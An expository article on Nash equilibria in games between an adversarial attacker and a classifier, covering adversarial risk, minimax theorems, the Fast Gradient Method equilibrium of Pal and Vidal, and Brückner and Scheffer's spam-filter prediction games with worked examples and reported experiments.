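# Pure and Mixed Nash Equilibria in Games Between an Attacker and a Classifier

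## The game between attacker and classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or one of ten object names for a small photograph. Many classifiers that rarely make mistakes on ordinary inputs perform badly when someone alters the inputs slightly. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and with images the alteration can be too small for a person to see. Researchers have proposed many defences, but Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) observe in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that most either failed against newer attacks or required too much computation.

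In this game, an attacker changes inputs to cause errors, and a defender chooses a classifier to keep errors few. Each player's best move depends on what the other does. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Some versions of the game have an equilibrium in which neither side randomises, so the attacker could announce its attack in advance and lose nothing. Other versions have no such equilibrium, and at least one side does better by randomising. Which case holds depends on the classifiers available to the defender, the number of classes, the attacker's penalty for changing an input, and who moves first.

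### Adversarial risk

Write h for the classifier and (x, y) for an input x with its true label y, drawn at random from the data distribution. The zero-one loss ℓ(h, x, y) is 1 if h labels x wrongly and 0 if it labels x correctly, so its average over the data is the ordinary error rate. The attacker may replace x by any x′ whose distance d(x, x′) from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The true label stays the same. The adversarial risk of h is the expected loss when the attacker does the most harm to every input:

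R(h) = E( max of ℓ(h, x′, y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε )

In words, R(h) is the share of inputs that have at least one wrongly labelled point within reach.

The rest of this section uses a small example with four equally likely inputs, each a number on a line. The inputs 0.3 and 2 have the label +1, and −0.4 and −3 have the label −1. The defender picks a threshold t, and the classifier assigns +1 to inputs above t and −1 to inputs below it. An input exactly on the threshold counts as an error whatever its label. The attacker's budget is 0.5.

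With t = 0 the classifier makes no errors on the original inputs. The attacker can push the input at 0.3 down to −0.2 and the one at −0.4 up to 0.1, both across the threshold. The other two are too far away to cross, so the adversarial risk is 1/2. Moving the threshold to −0.3 reduces the risk to 1/4, because the attacker can then push only the input at −0.4 across. No threshold does better, because protecting the input at 0.3 requires t below −0.2, while protecting the one at −0.4 requires t above 0.1.

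The formula compares the classifier's answer at x′ with the label of the original x, even if the attacker has moved x into the other class's region. For this reason, as Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, the best possible classifier on clean data can still have positive adversarial risk, and zero risk is possible only if the classes are at least 2ε apart. (In the example, the two inner points are 0.7 apart, which is less than 2ε = 1.) Other definitions behave differently, including one that counts any changed prediction as a failure, even if the original prediction was wrong. For some very irregular classifiers on general spaces, the maximum inside the formula may not have a well-defined average. Pydi and Jog show that in Euclidean space the average is well-defined for any classifier whose decision region has a well-defined volume.

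Let a be an attack and r(h, a) the expected zero-one loss of h on the inputs after a has moved them. The attacker gains r(h, a) and the defender loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. R(h) is then the largest payoff the attacker can get against h.

### Matching pennies

A pure strategy is a single definite choice, such as one classifier or one attack. A best response is a strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. A pure equilibrium is a pair of pure strategies, each a best response to the other. Matching pennies is the standard example of a game without a pure equilibrium. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. The row player wins a penny if the coins match, and the column player wins it if they differ. The table gives the row player's payoff.

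| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | +1 | −1 |
| Row plays tails | −1 | +1 |

In every cell, one player would prefer to switch. If both coins show heads, the column player would prefer tails. If the column player switches to tails, the row player would then prefer tails too, and so on around the table.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution from which a player draws a pure strategy. Suppose the row player shows heads with probability p. The row player's expected payoff is 2p − 1 if the column player shows heads and 1 − 2p if the column player shows tails. The lower of these is negative unless p = 1/2, when both are zero. The same argument applies to the column player, so it is a mixed equilibrium with payoff 0 for each player to toss a fair coin.

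Heads and tails do equally well against the fair toss, so each is a pure best response, even though the game has no pure equilibrium. Narahari (2012) proves more generally in *Matrix Games* that, in games with finitely many strategies, at least one best response to any mixed strategy is pure. This is because the payoff from a mixture is an average of the payoffs from its pure strategies, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

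### When a pure equilibrium exists

The payoff with best play may depend on who moves first. If the defender commits to a classifier and the attacker then replies to it, the payoff is the min-max:

min over h of ( max over a of r(h, a) )

This is the lowest adversarial risk the defender can achieve. If the attacker commits first and the defender replies, it is the max-min:

max over a of ( min over h of r(h, a) )

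The max-min never exceeds the min-max. *Minimax theorems*, a page of lecture notes from the University of Michigan, gives a short proof. For any classifier h₀ and any attack a₀, the smallest payoff against a₀ is at most r(h₀, a₀), which is at most the largest payoff against h₀. This holds for every pair, so it holds for the a₀ that maximizes the first quantity and the h₀ that minimizes the last. A player never does worse by moving second, because they can see the other's choice and adapt to it. The duality gap, which is the min-max minus the max-min, measures how much a player gains by moving second. In matching pennies with pure strategies, the row player gets −1 when moving first and +1 when moving second, so the gap is 2.

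A pure equilibrium exists exactly when the gap is zero and each player has a pure strategy that reaches the common value. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) prove this for all two-player zero-sum games in *Zero Sum Games*. Suppose first that h\* and a\* are best responses to each other. Then r(h\*, a\*) is the largest payoff against h\*, so the min-max is at most r(h\*, a\*). It is also the smallest payoff against a\*, so the max-min is at least r(h\*, a\*). The min-max is therefore at most the max-min. Since the min-max can never be less than the max-min, the two are equal, and h\* and a\* reach the common value.

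Conversely, suppose both values equal v, no attack gets more than v against h\*, and a\* gets at least v against every classifier. Then r(h\*, a\*) is at most v and at least v, so it equals v. Neither player can do better by switching alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. Mathematicians also call such a pair a saddle point, because the payoff there is a minimum over the defender's choices and a maximum over the attacker's.

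A game can have a value but no equilibrium, because an equilibrium requires both players to reach that value. Suppose the defender chooses any number u greater than zero and loses u whatever the attacker does. Both orders of play give a value of zero because the defender can get as close to zero as desired, but no equilibrium exists because the defender can always do better by choosing a smaller u. In the classification game, Meunier and colleagues find that an optimal attack always exists once the attacker may randomise, but an optimal defence may not exist. They therefore also work with approximate equilibria, in which the defence comes within some small δ of the optimum.

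Osborne and Rubinstein deduce from the criterion that all equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same payoff, and that any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. So it makes sense to call an attack optimal without naming the classifier it faces.

The threshold game has a pure equilibrium, in which the attacker moves the input at 0.3 to −0.2 and the one at −0.4 to 0.1, and the defender chooses t = −0.3. The attack puts a +1 input below a −1 input, so every threshold misclassifies at least one of them and the defender's risk is at least 1/4. The lowest adversarial risk was also 1/4, at t = −0.3, so neither player can do better by switching strategy. The attacker would lose nothing by publishing this attack beforehand.

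### Three meanings of a deterministic attack

"Deterministic attack" can mean three different things, and a result about one need not hold for the others.

An optimal attack most often means a best response to a known classifier. Standard attack software, such as the projected gradient descent that Meunier and colleagues run in their experiments, takes a model and an image and searches for a nearby image that fools the model. An exact best response always exists, and needs no randomness, under two mild conditions: the loss is bounded, and wherever it jumps as the input moves, it takes the higher value at the jump. Counting an input on the decision boundary as an error satisfies the second condition. In Euclidean space the set of points within distance ε of x is closed and bounded, so the loss reaches its maximum somewhere in it, and the attacker moves x there. A measurable selection theorem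 lets the attacker make these choices for all inputs at once so that they form a measurable map. The same argument works against a defender who randomises, with the probability of error in place of the loss. Meunier and colleagues conclude that against a fixed defence, an attacker who may move each input at random is exactly as powerful as one who moves it to a single point. Pydi and Jog reach the same conclusion by comparing definitions of adversarial risk in which attacks are maps, random rules or shifts of the whole data distribution. When the loss jumps only in the way described above, all these definitions give the same value.

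A fixed attack is one that the attacker chooses before seeing the classifier and does not adapt to it. It is deterministic if it sends each labelled input to one definite place, and randomised if it may send the same labelled input to different places with given probabilities. A deterministic attack can put the attacker at a disadvantage, because a defender who knows where each input will go can train on exactly those places, much as the column player in matching pennies benefits from knowing that the row player will show heads. The player who moves first is the one who needs to randomise. The defender moves second here and, as Meunier and colleagues note, can do as well with a single classifier as by randomising, at least in the limit.

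An even more restricted attacker can only choose one vector v, of length at most ε, and add it to every input. This is still a fixed attack, since it sends each input to one place, but the restriction can change whether a pure equilibrium exists. In the threshold game, v is a single number between −0.5 and 0.5. If the attacker announces v, the defender shifts the threshold by v and makes no errors, so the max-min is 0. If the defender announces t, the attacker can always push one of the two inner inputs across it. No single shift can push both across t = 0, so the min-max is 1/4. The gap is therefore 1/4 and there is no pure equilibrium, although there was one with the same data, budget and thresholds when the attacker could move each input separately.

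Randomising closes the gap at an error of 1/8. The attacker adds 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. Every threshold misclassifies at least one of the +1 input shifted to −0.2 and the −1 input shifted to 0.1. Each of these cases has probability 1/4 × 1/2, so the expected error is at least 1/8. The defender chooses the threshold −0.3 or 0.2 with equal probability. Only shifts of at least 0.1 cause an error against the lower threshold, and only shifts of −0.1 or below cause one against the higher. Any shift v therefore succeeds against at most one of the two, which keeps the expected error at or below 1/8.

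Randomness is therefore not an issue for a best response to a known classifier, but for fixed attacks, including single vectors, the best deterministic choice may do worse than the best randomised one.

### What the minimax theorems require

A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the min-max and the max-min are equal. John von Neumann proved the first one in 1928, for games in which each player has finitely many pure strategies and may mix them, and the payoff is the expected value. In these games the two values are equal and a mixed equilibrium exists for any payoff table. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem, with Application*, extended the result to infinitely many pure strategies, provided that each player's strategy set is compact (in Euclidean space, closed and bounded) and the payoff varies continuously with both choices. Neither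 theorem guarantees an equilibrium in pure strategies. For example, matching pennies satisfies the conditions of both theorems but has no pure equilibrium.

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved a result that can apply to pure strategies directly. It requires the following:

- Both strategy sets are convex, so that any point between two strategies is again a strategy, and at least one set is compact.
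- The payoff is quasi-convex in the minimising player's choice: at a point between two strategies it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. In the maximising player's choice it is quasi-concave, meaning that it never falls below the smaller.
- The payoff may jump, but only in one direction for each player. At a jump it must take the higher value as the maximiser's choice varies and the lower value as the minimiser's does.

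Under these conditions the min-max and the max-min are equal. Sion also shows that the rule about jumps cannot simply be dropped. In his counterexample, each player picks a number between 0 and 1. The payoff is 0 if the maximiser's number is below 1/2 and the minimiser's is 0, or if the maximiser's is at least 1/2 and the minimiser's is 1. Otherwise the payoff is 1. The game meets every condition except the rule about jumps, yet the min-max and the max-min differ by 1, the largest gap possible when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The game is close to matching pennies, since the minimiser tries to guess which half of the interval contains the maximiser's number.

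When the loss is convex in the minimiser's choice, the minimiser may not need to randomise even if the maximiser does. *MinMax MPC of linear models* (Rawlings and Mannini, 2025) sets an exercise in which the minimiser chooses any real number u, the maximiser chooses w = 1 or w = −1, and the minimiser's loss is (u − w)². A minimiser who goes first does best with u = 0 and loses 1, while one who goes second can copy w and lose nothing. If the maximiser instead chooses w by tossing a fair coin, the expected loss is u² + 1, which is never below 1, so going second no longer helps the minimiser. The minimiser still plays u = 0 every time, but the maximiser has to randomise. Allowing every w between −1 and 1 would not change this, because the loss is convex in w rather than concave.

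Meunier and colleagues prove a result with the same structure for classifiers. If the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters and the set of parameters is convex, there is no gap even when the defender must use one deterministic classifier. Their theorem allows randomised attacks, though, so it does not imply that a deterministic fixed attack is optimal. The theorem also does not cover zero-one loss, which is not convex, and Meunier and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for it under attack.

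The threshold game shows how zero-one loss breaks the conditions. After the attacker's equilibrium move, with a +1 input at −0.2 and a −1 input at 0.1, the thresholds −0.3 and 0.2 each have risk 1/4, but the threshold halfway between them, −0.05, has risk 1/2. The thresholds that achieve 1/4 therefore form two separate pieces, and the payoff is not quasi-convex in t. Glicksberg's continuity condition also fails, because a tiny movement across the threshold changes the loss from 0 to 1. Sion's theorem allows jumps, but it requires the payoff to take the higher value at each jump in the attacker's move and the lower value at each jump in the defender's. Counting ties as errors gives the higher value in both cases, which violates the defender's requirement. Counting them as correct would violate the attacker's instead.

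Larger sets of classifiers can have the same difficulty. A defender with a finite base set, a short list of deterministic classifiers to choose from or mix, has no classifier between one entry and the next. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can produce a network that makes errors neither original makes. If the defender may label any region of the input space 1, two regions have no average that is itself a region, so Pydi and Jog could not use Ky Fan's related minimax theorem and turned to other tools. Mixing restores convexity on the defender's side because an average of two probability distributions is also a distribution. Meunier and colleagues use this to prove that the game has no gap when both sides randomise.

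These conditions are all sufficient for a pure equilibrium, but none is necessary. The threshold game in which the attacker moves each input separately violates them and still has a pure equilibrium. If the attacker must instead move every input by the same vector, the game has no pure equilibrium, even though the defender's thresholds and the zero-one loss are unchanged.

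## A fixed classifier with a locally flat boundary: one attack is best against every defence

The threshold game no longer had a pure equilibrium when the attacker had to move every input by the same vector. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, put that restriction on the defender instead. In their game, neither player can change the classifier. The attacker adds a vector a(x), which may differ from input to input, to each input x. The defender adds a single vector v to all inputs without seeing them. Both vectors have Euclidean length at most ε, and the classifier then labels x + a(x) + v.

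Pal and Vidal give two reasons for restricting the defender in this way. Many defences of the time treated every input alike, for example by smoothing it or rounding its pixel values. A defender also usually receives an input after the attack and has to repair it without knowing the original or its label.

Under these rules, the same deterministic attack is best whichever v the defender picks, and a pure equilibrium exists. The proof requires the classifier's decision boundary to be flat near each input, and most of the dispute about the result concerns that assumption.

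### Why the best attack does not depend on the defence

The classifier computes a number f(x) and assigns x to class +1 if f(x) is positive and class −1 if it is negative, so the decision boundary is the set where f(x) = 0. Pal and Vidal take the classifier's answer on the original input as the true label, so only the two added vectors can cause errors.

To decide who wins, they replace f near each input by its linear approximation:

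f_L(x′) = f(x) + ∇f(x) · (x′ − x)

The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction where f increases fastest, and its length is the rate of that increase. The attacker gets +1 if f_L has a different sign at x + a(x) + v than at x, and −1 if the sign is the same; the defender gets the negative of this payoff. If the sign changes for a share r of the inputs, the attacker's average payoff is 2r − 1.

Write s for the label of x and g for the gradient there. Multiplying f_L by s gives a margin that stays positive as long as the answer is right:

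s · f_L(x + a + v) = |f(x)| + s g·v + s g·a

The attacker controls only the last term, and v does not appear in it. So the attacker should make s g·a as small as possible, whatever the defender does. The product of two vectors of given length is smallest when they point in opposite directions, which gives

a(x) = −ε s g / ‖g‖

This attack, the Fast Gradient Method (FGM), takes a step of length ε straight towards the boundary, which lowers the margin by ε‖g‖. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues earlier proposed a version, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, for attackers who can change each pixel only by a limited amount, rather than having a limit on the total length of the change.

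No other attack produces a smaller margin than FGM, so if any attack succeeds on x after the shift v, FGM succeeds too. This holds for every v, so FGM also succeeds at least as often as any other attack when the defender draws v at random. Pal and Vidal prove this geometrically. If some vector carries the shifted input across a flat boundary, rotating the vector until it is perpendicular to the boundary leaves the input on the far side.

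Game theorists call such a strategy weakly dominant, because no other strategy does better against any choice by the opponent. This is stronger than being a best response to one known defence. The attacker still needs the classifier to compute the gradient, but can ignore the defence.

### The defender's best shift

The robust set R(x) contains the shifts v that protect x against every attack. Because FGM is the best attack, it is enough to check the margin that FGM leaves:

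R(x) = { v : ‖v‖ ≤ ε and |f(x)| + s g·v − ε‖g‖ ≥ 0 }

The distance from x to the linearised boundary is |f(x)|/‖g‖. The condition therefore requires the shifted input to lie on its own side of the boundary and at least ε away from it. An input at distance 2ε or more is safe under every allowed shift. An input at a smaller distance d is safe only if the shift moves it at least ε − d away from the boundary, so an input closer than ε is unsafe without a shift.

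Let φ(v) be the share of the data whose robust set contains v. If the attacker uses FGM and the defender uses the shift v, the classifier gets a share φ(v) of the answers right and the rest wrong, so the attacker's payoff is 1 − 2φ(v). The defender picks a shift v\* that maximizes φ, which makes the attacker's equilibrium payoff 1 − 2φ(v\*). This payoff can range from 1, when φ(v\*) is 0 and the attacker fools the classifier on every input, to −1, when φ(v\*) is 1 and the attacker never succeeds.

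The following example is on a line, with f(x) = x, ε = 1 and three equally likely inputs. As in the formula for R(x), an input that lands exactly on the boundary counts as correct, whereas in the threshold game it counted as an error.

| Input | Label | Shifts that protect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −0.5 to 1 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −1 to −0.5 |

With no defence (v = 0), only the input at 1.5 is safe, and the attacker's payoff is 1/3. Any shift v from 0.5 to 1 protects both positive inputs and lowers the payoff to −1/3. No shift protects all three inputs, because the one at 0.5 is safe only if v is at least 0.5, and the one at −0.5 is safe only if v is at most −0.5.

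Suppose the defender picks v = 0.75. FGM moves the inputs to −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the shift then moves them to 0.25, 1.25 and 1.25, where only the third has the wrong sign. Neither player can do better by switching alone. However, the third input, which starts at −0.5, would end up on the wrong side, at 0.25, even without an attack. On a line, adding v to every input is the same as moving the threshold to −v, so a shift that protects one class makes the other more vulnerable.

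In the paper's theorem, the equilibrium defence draws v uniformly at random from all the shifts that maximise φ. Pal and Vidal call this randomised smoothing, though the name more often refers to a classifier that adds Gaussian noise to an input and returns the most frequent answer. The randomness doesn't help the defender, since no mixture does better against FGM than the best single shift in it. Pal and Vidal point out that putting all the probability on one v\* does equally well, so FGM and v\* form a pure equilibrium.

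If the defender randomises, the set of shifts it uses greatly affects how many inputs it protects. In the illustration, noise spread evenly from −1 to 1 protects 5/12 of the inputs on average, while the best single shift protects 2/3.

Like the threshold game, this one has a pure equilibrium even though it fails the convexity condition in Sion's theorem. The equilibrium exists because FGM is a dominant attack. The attacker would play it whether moving first or second, so the order of play does not affect the payoff.

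### Computing the shift from data

In practice the defender has a sample of n inputs instead of the full distribution. Each input gives one linear inequality in v, and the defender looks for a v of length at most ε that satisfies as many inequalities as possible. With two inputs, the defender only has to check whether some allowed v satisfies both inequalities and, if none does, choose which input to protect. With many inputs, the boundaries of the robust sets cut the ball of allowed shifts into too many regions to check. Pal and Vidal replace each yes-or-no count with a ramp function and use gradient ascent, which is not guaranteed to find the best shift.

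Pal and Vidal also bound the error from estimating φ on a sample. For n inputs with m dimensions, the largest difference between the estimate and the true φ is on average at most 4√(m log n / n). This bound goes to zero as n grows, but slowly for images. Two classes of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have about 12,000 training images of 784 pixels each, which gives a bound of about 3, while φ never exceeds 1. They report that the estimates converged faster than this in their experiments.

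### What the experiments measured

Pal and Vidal trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell two classes apart, for every pair of classes in MNIST and in Fashion-MNIST, a similar set with pictures of clothing. The network uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Besides FGM, they ran projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes ten FGM steps, recomputes the gradient each time and rescales the total change to length ε. The defence was a single computed shift, so the experiments concern the pure version of the equilibrium. The figures are means over all pairs.

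| Attack | Defence | MNIST, approximate accuracy (%) | Fashion-MNIST, approximate accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| FGM | None | 53.3 | 47.4 |
| FGM | Best shift found | 71.2 | 67.4 |
| PGD | None | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| PGD | Best shift found | 94.0 | 90.3 |

The shift helps against both attacks. With or without it, FGM surprisingly lowers approximate accuracy more than PGD, which is normally the stronger attack. This happens because approximate accuracy is the accuracy of the linear approximation f_L, not of the network itself. PGD follows the network's gradients, which change from step to step, so it drifts away from the best direction against f_L. For the digits 0 and 1, Pal and Vidal also report the network's true accuracy.

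| Attack | Defence | True accuracy (%) | Approximate accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| FGM | None | 63.0 | 48.3 |
| FGM | Best shift found | 95.6 | 94.5 |
| PGD | None | 47.7 | 85.6 |
| PGD | Best shift found | 75.1 | 99.1 |

On the real network, PGD is the stronger attack. Against the shift, accuracy is 75.1% under PGD and 95.6% under FGM, so FGM is not a best response to this defence here. If the network were linear around each image, every PGD step would point the same way and the two attacks would coincide. The ranking in the first table was almost inevitable, because FGM is provably the best attack on f_L. That ranking is a check of the algebra and is little evidence about networks.

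The 75.1% may also overstate how well the defence works. Pal and Vidal computed the PGD perturbations on the undefended network and added v afterwards. Knowing v doesn't help an attacker when the boundary is flat, but when it is curved, running PGD on the already shifted input might find errors that this procedure missed.

### How flat the boundary has to be

The theorem applies to the true classifier if no data point lies within 2ε of a curved part of the boundary. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at corners, so for these networks the theorem applies if no data point lies within 2ε of a corner.

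The argument for a dominant attack can fail near a corner in the boundary. For example, let f(x) be the smaller of x's two coordinates, so that the classifier answers +1 only if both are positive, and take ε = 1 and an input at (1, 1.2). FGM subtracts 1 from the first coordinate. If the defender adds (0.6, −0.6), the input ends at (0.6, 0.6) and the attack fails, but subtracting 1 from the second coordinate would have put it at (1.6, −0.4) and succeeded. If the defender adds (−0.6, 0.6) instead, FGM succeeds and the other attack fails. The best attack therefore depends on the defence.

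Pal and Vidal argued that the corners have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the input space. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, replied that the region within 2ε of the corners does have volume and could be a large part of the space of images. Another reviewer raised a case in which the boundary is perfectly flat. If two parallel pieces of the boundary are less than 2ε apart, no shift can protect an input between them, but a linear approximation contains only one of the pieces.

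In their reply, the authors pointed to plots by David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each plot shows a plane through one image, spanned by the FGM direction and a random direction perpendicular to it, and the boundaries look nearly straight. The authors took this as evidence that images rarely lie near corners, but conceded that how to check this efficiently for a given image is an open research question. Two reviewers still wanted a proof. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) of *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* described the contribution as mainly theoretical and found the case for some of the assumptions unconvincing.

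Later measurements give the reviewers some support. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the curvature of the boundary near 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images. For each image they searched for a series of perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close, and compared these with random directions. The boundary curved considerably more in the close directions than in the random ones. It can therefore look straight in plots that pair the FGM direction with a random one, even when it bends in the directions an attacker would use.

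Paiton and colleagues also found much flatter boundaries after adversarial training, in which the designer trains the network on inputs perturbed to fool its current version. So Pal and Vidal's model probably fits adversarially trained networks better than ordinary ones. The error caused by the remaining curvature also depends on ε, so it can't be determined by measuring curvature alone.

The case for flatness is much stronger for networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step along the gradient is enough to change the sign of the output in two-layer networks of this kind. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended this to any constant number of layers, as long as no layer is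 extremely narrow compared with the others. With high probability, the network is so close to linear in a fairly large ball around an input that a gradient step flips the sign. The length of the step relative to the input shrinks like 1/√m in m dimensions. They left open whether training preserves this near-linearity.

### Defenders who see the attacked input

The other disputed assumption is that the defender must add the same vector to every input. One reviewer objected that many real defences, such as median filters, make changes that depend on the input. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) also call the restriction too strict in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, and let the defender see x + a(x) before choosing a perturbation.

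With this change, FGM may no longer be the best attack against every defence, even on a flat boundary. Take f(x) = x and ε = 1 again, with one input at 0.5 and one at −0.5. If the defender shifts both inputs by the same amount, FGM fools the classifier on at least one of them. But a defender who sees the attacked inputs can add 1 to whatever arrives at −0.5 and subtract 1 from whatever arrives at 0.5, which undoes both attacks. Against that defence, the attacker does better by leaving the inputs alone, because the defender then pushes both across the boundary.

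Wu and colleagues propose Hedge Defense, which moves each incoming image in the direction that raises the sum of the losses for all classes. They reason that adversarial training makes the loss for the true class change slowly, so the move raises the losses for the wrong classes more. Hedge Defense raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the best model they tested from 66.16% to 72.66% against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Uniform random noise raised it only to 67.76%.

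Wu and colleagues describe uniform noise over all allowed shifts as Pal and Vidal's equilibrium defence. The defence in the theorem uses noise over the best shifts only, and the line example shows that the two can differ greatly. The small gain from random noise is therefore weak evidence about the theorem.

The attacks in that comparison targeted the network without its defence. In a separate test on another model, Wu and colleagues let the attacker take Hedge Defense into account, and accuracy fell only from 66.38% to 65.78%, still above the undefended model's 63.17%. That attack used an approximate gradient, so a better attack might have lowered accuracy further. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested a range of recent defences that optimise at the moment of use. None significantly improved on a fixed defence,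 and some weakened the underlying model. Seeing the attacked input gives the defender more options in theory, but defenders have found it hard to use them to improve accuracy against a determined attacker.

An attack can also work against every defence for reasons unrelated to flat boundaries. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) present their results as a generalisation of Pal and Vidal's to a broader class of attacks and defences, with a slightly different payoff. Their attacker must produce inputs that look like ordinary data to every defender with a given amount of computing power and that cause every such defender to make many errors, but these inputs need not be within a distance ε of an original input. They call this a transferable attack and construct one for an artificial task using fully homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on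 encrypted data.

The defender loses there because it lacks computing power, whereas it loses in Pal and Vidal's game because no single shift works for every input. Głuch and colleagues also prove that transferable attacks are impossible for tasks of bounded VC dimension, which limits how many different labellings a family of classifiers can produce. These tasks always have a defence that either answers mostly correctly or detects the attack, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

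## Linear classifiers: a pure equilibrium that training may fail to reach

In Pal and Vidal's game, the defender could shift the classifier's inputs but not change the classifier itself. A defender who trains the classifier has many more options. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and picks the class by the sign of the sum. Two groups of researchers have each proved that a game of this kind can have a pure equilibrium. In one game, a spam filter and the senders of e-mail each minimise a different cost. The other game is zero-sum, and the usual way of training a robust classifier can jump back and forth forever without reaching the equilibrium.

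### A spam filter and senders with separate costs

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, introduced the first game. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, corrected and extended it. The filter chooses a list of weights w and blocks an e-mail x if its score w·x is positive. At the same moment the senders, whom the model treats as a single player, replace each e-mail x_i in a sample of n by a new version x′_i. With equal weight on every e-mail, the two costs are

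filter: average of ℓ(w·x′_i, y_i) + ρ_f ‖w‖² / 2

senders: average of ℓ(w·x′_i, −1) + ρ_s × average of ‖x′_i − x_i‖² / 2

Here y_i is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and ℓ(z, y) = log(1 + e^(−yz)) is the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for zero-one loss. The senders' loss always uses the label −1, because any sender is worse off when the filter blocks their message. The filter and the senders therefore want opposite outcomes for spam but the same outcome for legitimate mail, so the game is not zero-sum. The senders can change a message by any amount, but they incur a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the original and the changed message.

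Suppose the sample is one spam e-mail with a single feature, x = 1, and ρ_f = ρ_s = 1. If the sender could not change the e-mail, the filter would choose w ≈ 0.40. At the equilibrium, the sender moves x to about 0.80 and the filter lowers w to about 0.35. Moving x further would lower the e-mail's score, but the added penalty for distance would outweigh the sender's gain.

If this game has two equilibria and each player plays its strategy from a different one, both may do arbitrarily badly, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game. Brückner and colleagues therefore argue that playing an equilibrium strategy is rational only if the equilibrium is unique.

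### What each condition does in the proof

The existence result assumes convex, twice differentiable losses, strongly convex penalties (penalties whose curvature stays above some positive number), and convex, compact strategy sets. Each player's cost is then continuous, and convex in that player's own choice, so the game has a pure equilibrium by a standard theorem. The theorem applies because the senders *minimise* a convex cost, and it would not apply to an attacker who maximised the filter's convex loss.

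Uniqueness takes more. Put each player's gradient, with respect to its own choice, into one long vector g(z), where z stands for both choices together. If z and z′ are both equilibria, neither player can lower its cost by moving towards the other equilibrium, which implies

(g(z) − g(z′)) · (z − z′) ≤ 0

The proof shows that this product is always positive when z and z′ differ, so there cannot be two equilibria. To do this it splits the matrix of derivatives of g into three parts, and there is one condition for each:

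- The two losses must have the same curvature at every score. The part of the matrix that contains the second derivatives then becomes a sum of squares, which is never negative.
- The product ρ_f ρ_s must be large enough. The second part has the penalties on its diagonal and the slopes of the losses off it, and strong penalties let the diagonal dominate.
- Either both players give each e-mail the same weight, or the cost of changing one e-mail does not depend on changes to the others. This keeps what is left of the penalties from contributing anything negative.

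For logistic loss with equal weights, the second condition holds whenever ρ_f ρ_s ≥ 1. If senders can easily change their mail, the filter has to keep its weights small for the guarantee to apply.

The original 2009 proof relied on the false claim that if two matrices each have eigenvalues with positive real parts, their sum does too. Kanzow found the mistake, and the three conditions above are from the corrected theorem.

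The equal-curvature condition also rules out most zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is the negative of the other's, so their curvatures have opposite signs and can be equal only if both are zero, which means the loss is linear.

### The e-mail experiments

Brückner and colleagues tested the theory on four collections of e-mail, each containing between 75,496 and 169,612 messages. They first checked uniqueness by running two solvers from random starting points on samples of 400 messages. Every run reached the same equilibrium when the penalties satisfied the bound, and also when they violated it by a factor of up to four, so the bound is stricter than necessary. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

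They then compared ordinary logistic regression with the filter from the equilibrium, which they call Nash logistic regression. The table gives the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked mail that is spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. A perfect filter scores 1.

| Collection | Ordinary filter, mail unchanged | Nash filter, mail unchanged | Ordinary filter, equilibrium attack | Nash filter, equilibrium attack |
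|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter does better against the attack and slightly worse without it. Since the attack comes from the same model as the filter, this mostly confirms that the solvers work.

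A more convincing test used filters trained on old messages and real mail from later dates, with 20 successive batches from each collection, 80 in all. Nash logistic regression was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression on 59 batches and significantly worse on 5. A Nash version of the support vector machine, another standard linear classifier, beat the ordinary version on 65 and lost on 2. Each Nash filter also beat a worst-case filter, designed for an adversary who deletes the 25 most damaging words from each spam message, on 57 batches. The logistic version lost to it on 5 and the support vector version on 3. These results support the argument for modelling what senders want, rather than assuming they only want to hurt the filter, but they don't show that real spammers play the equilibrium.

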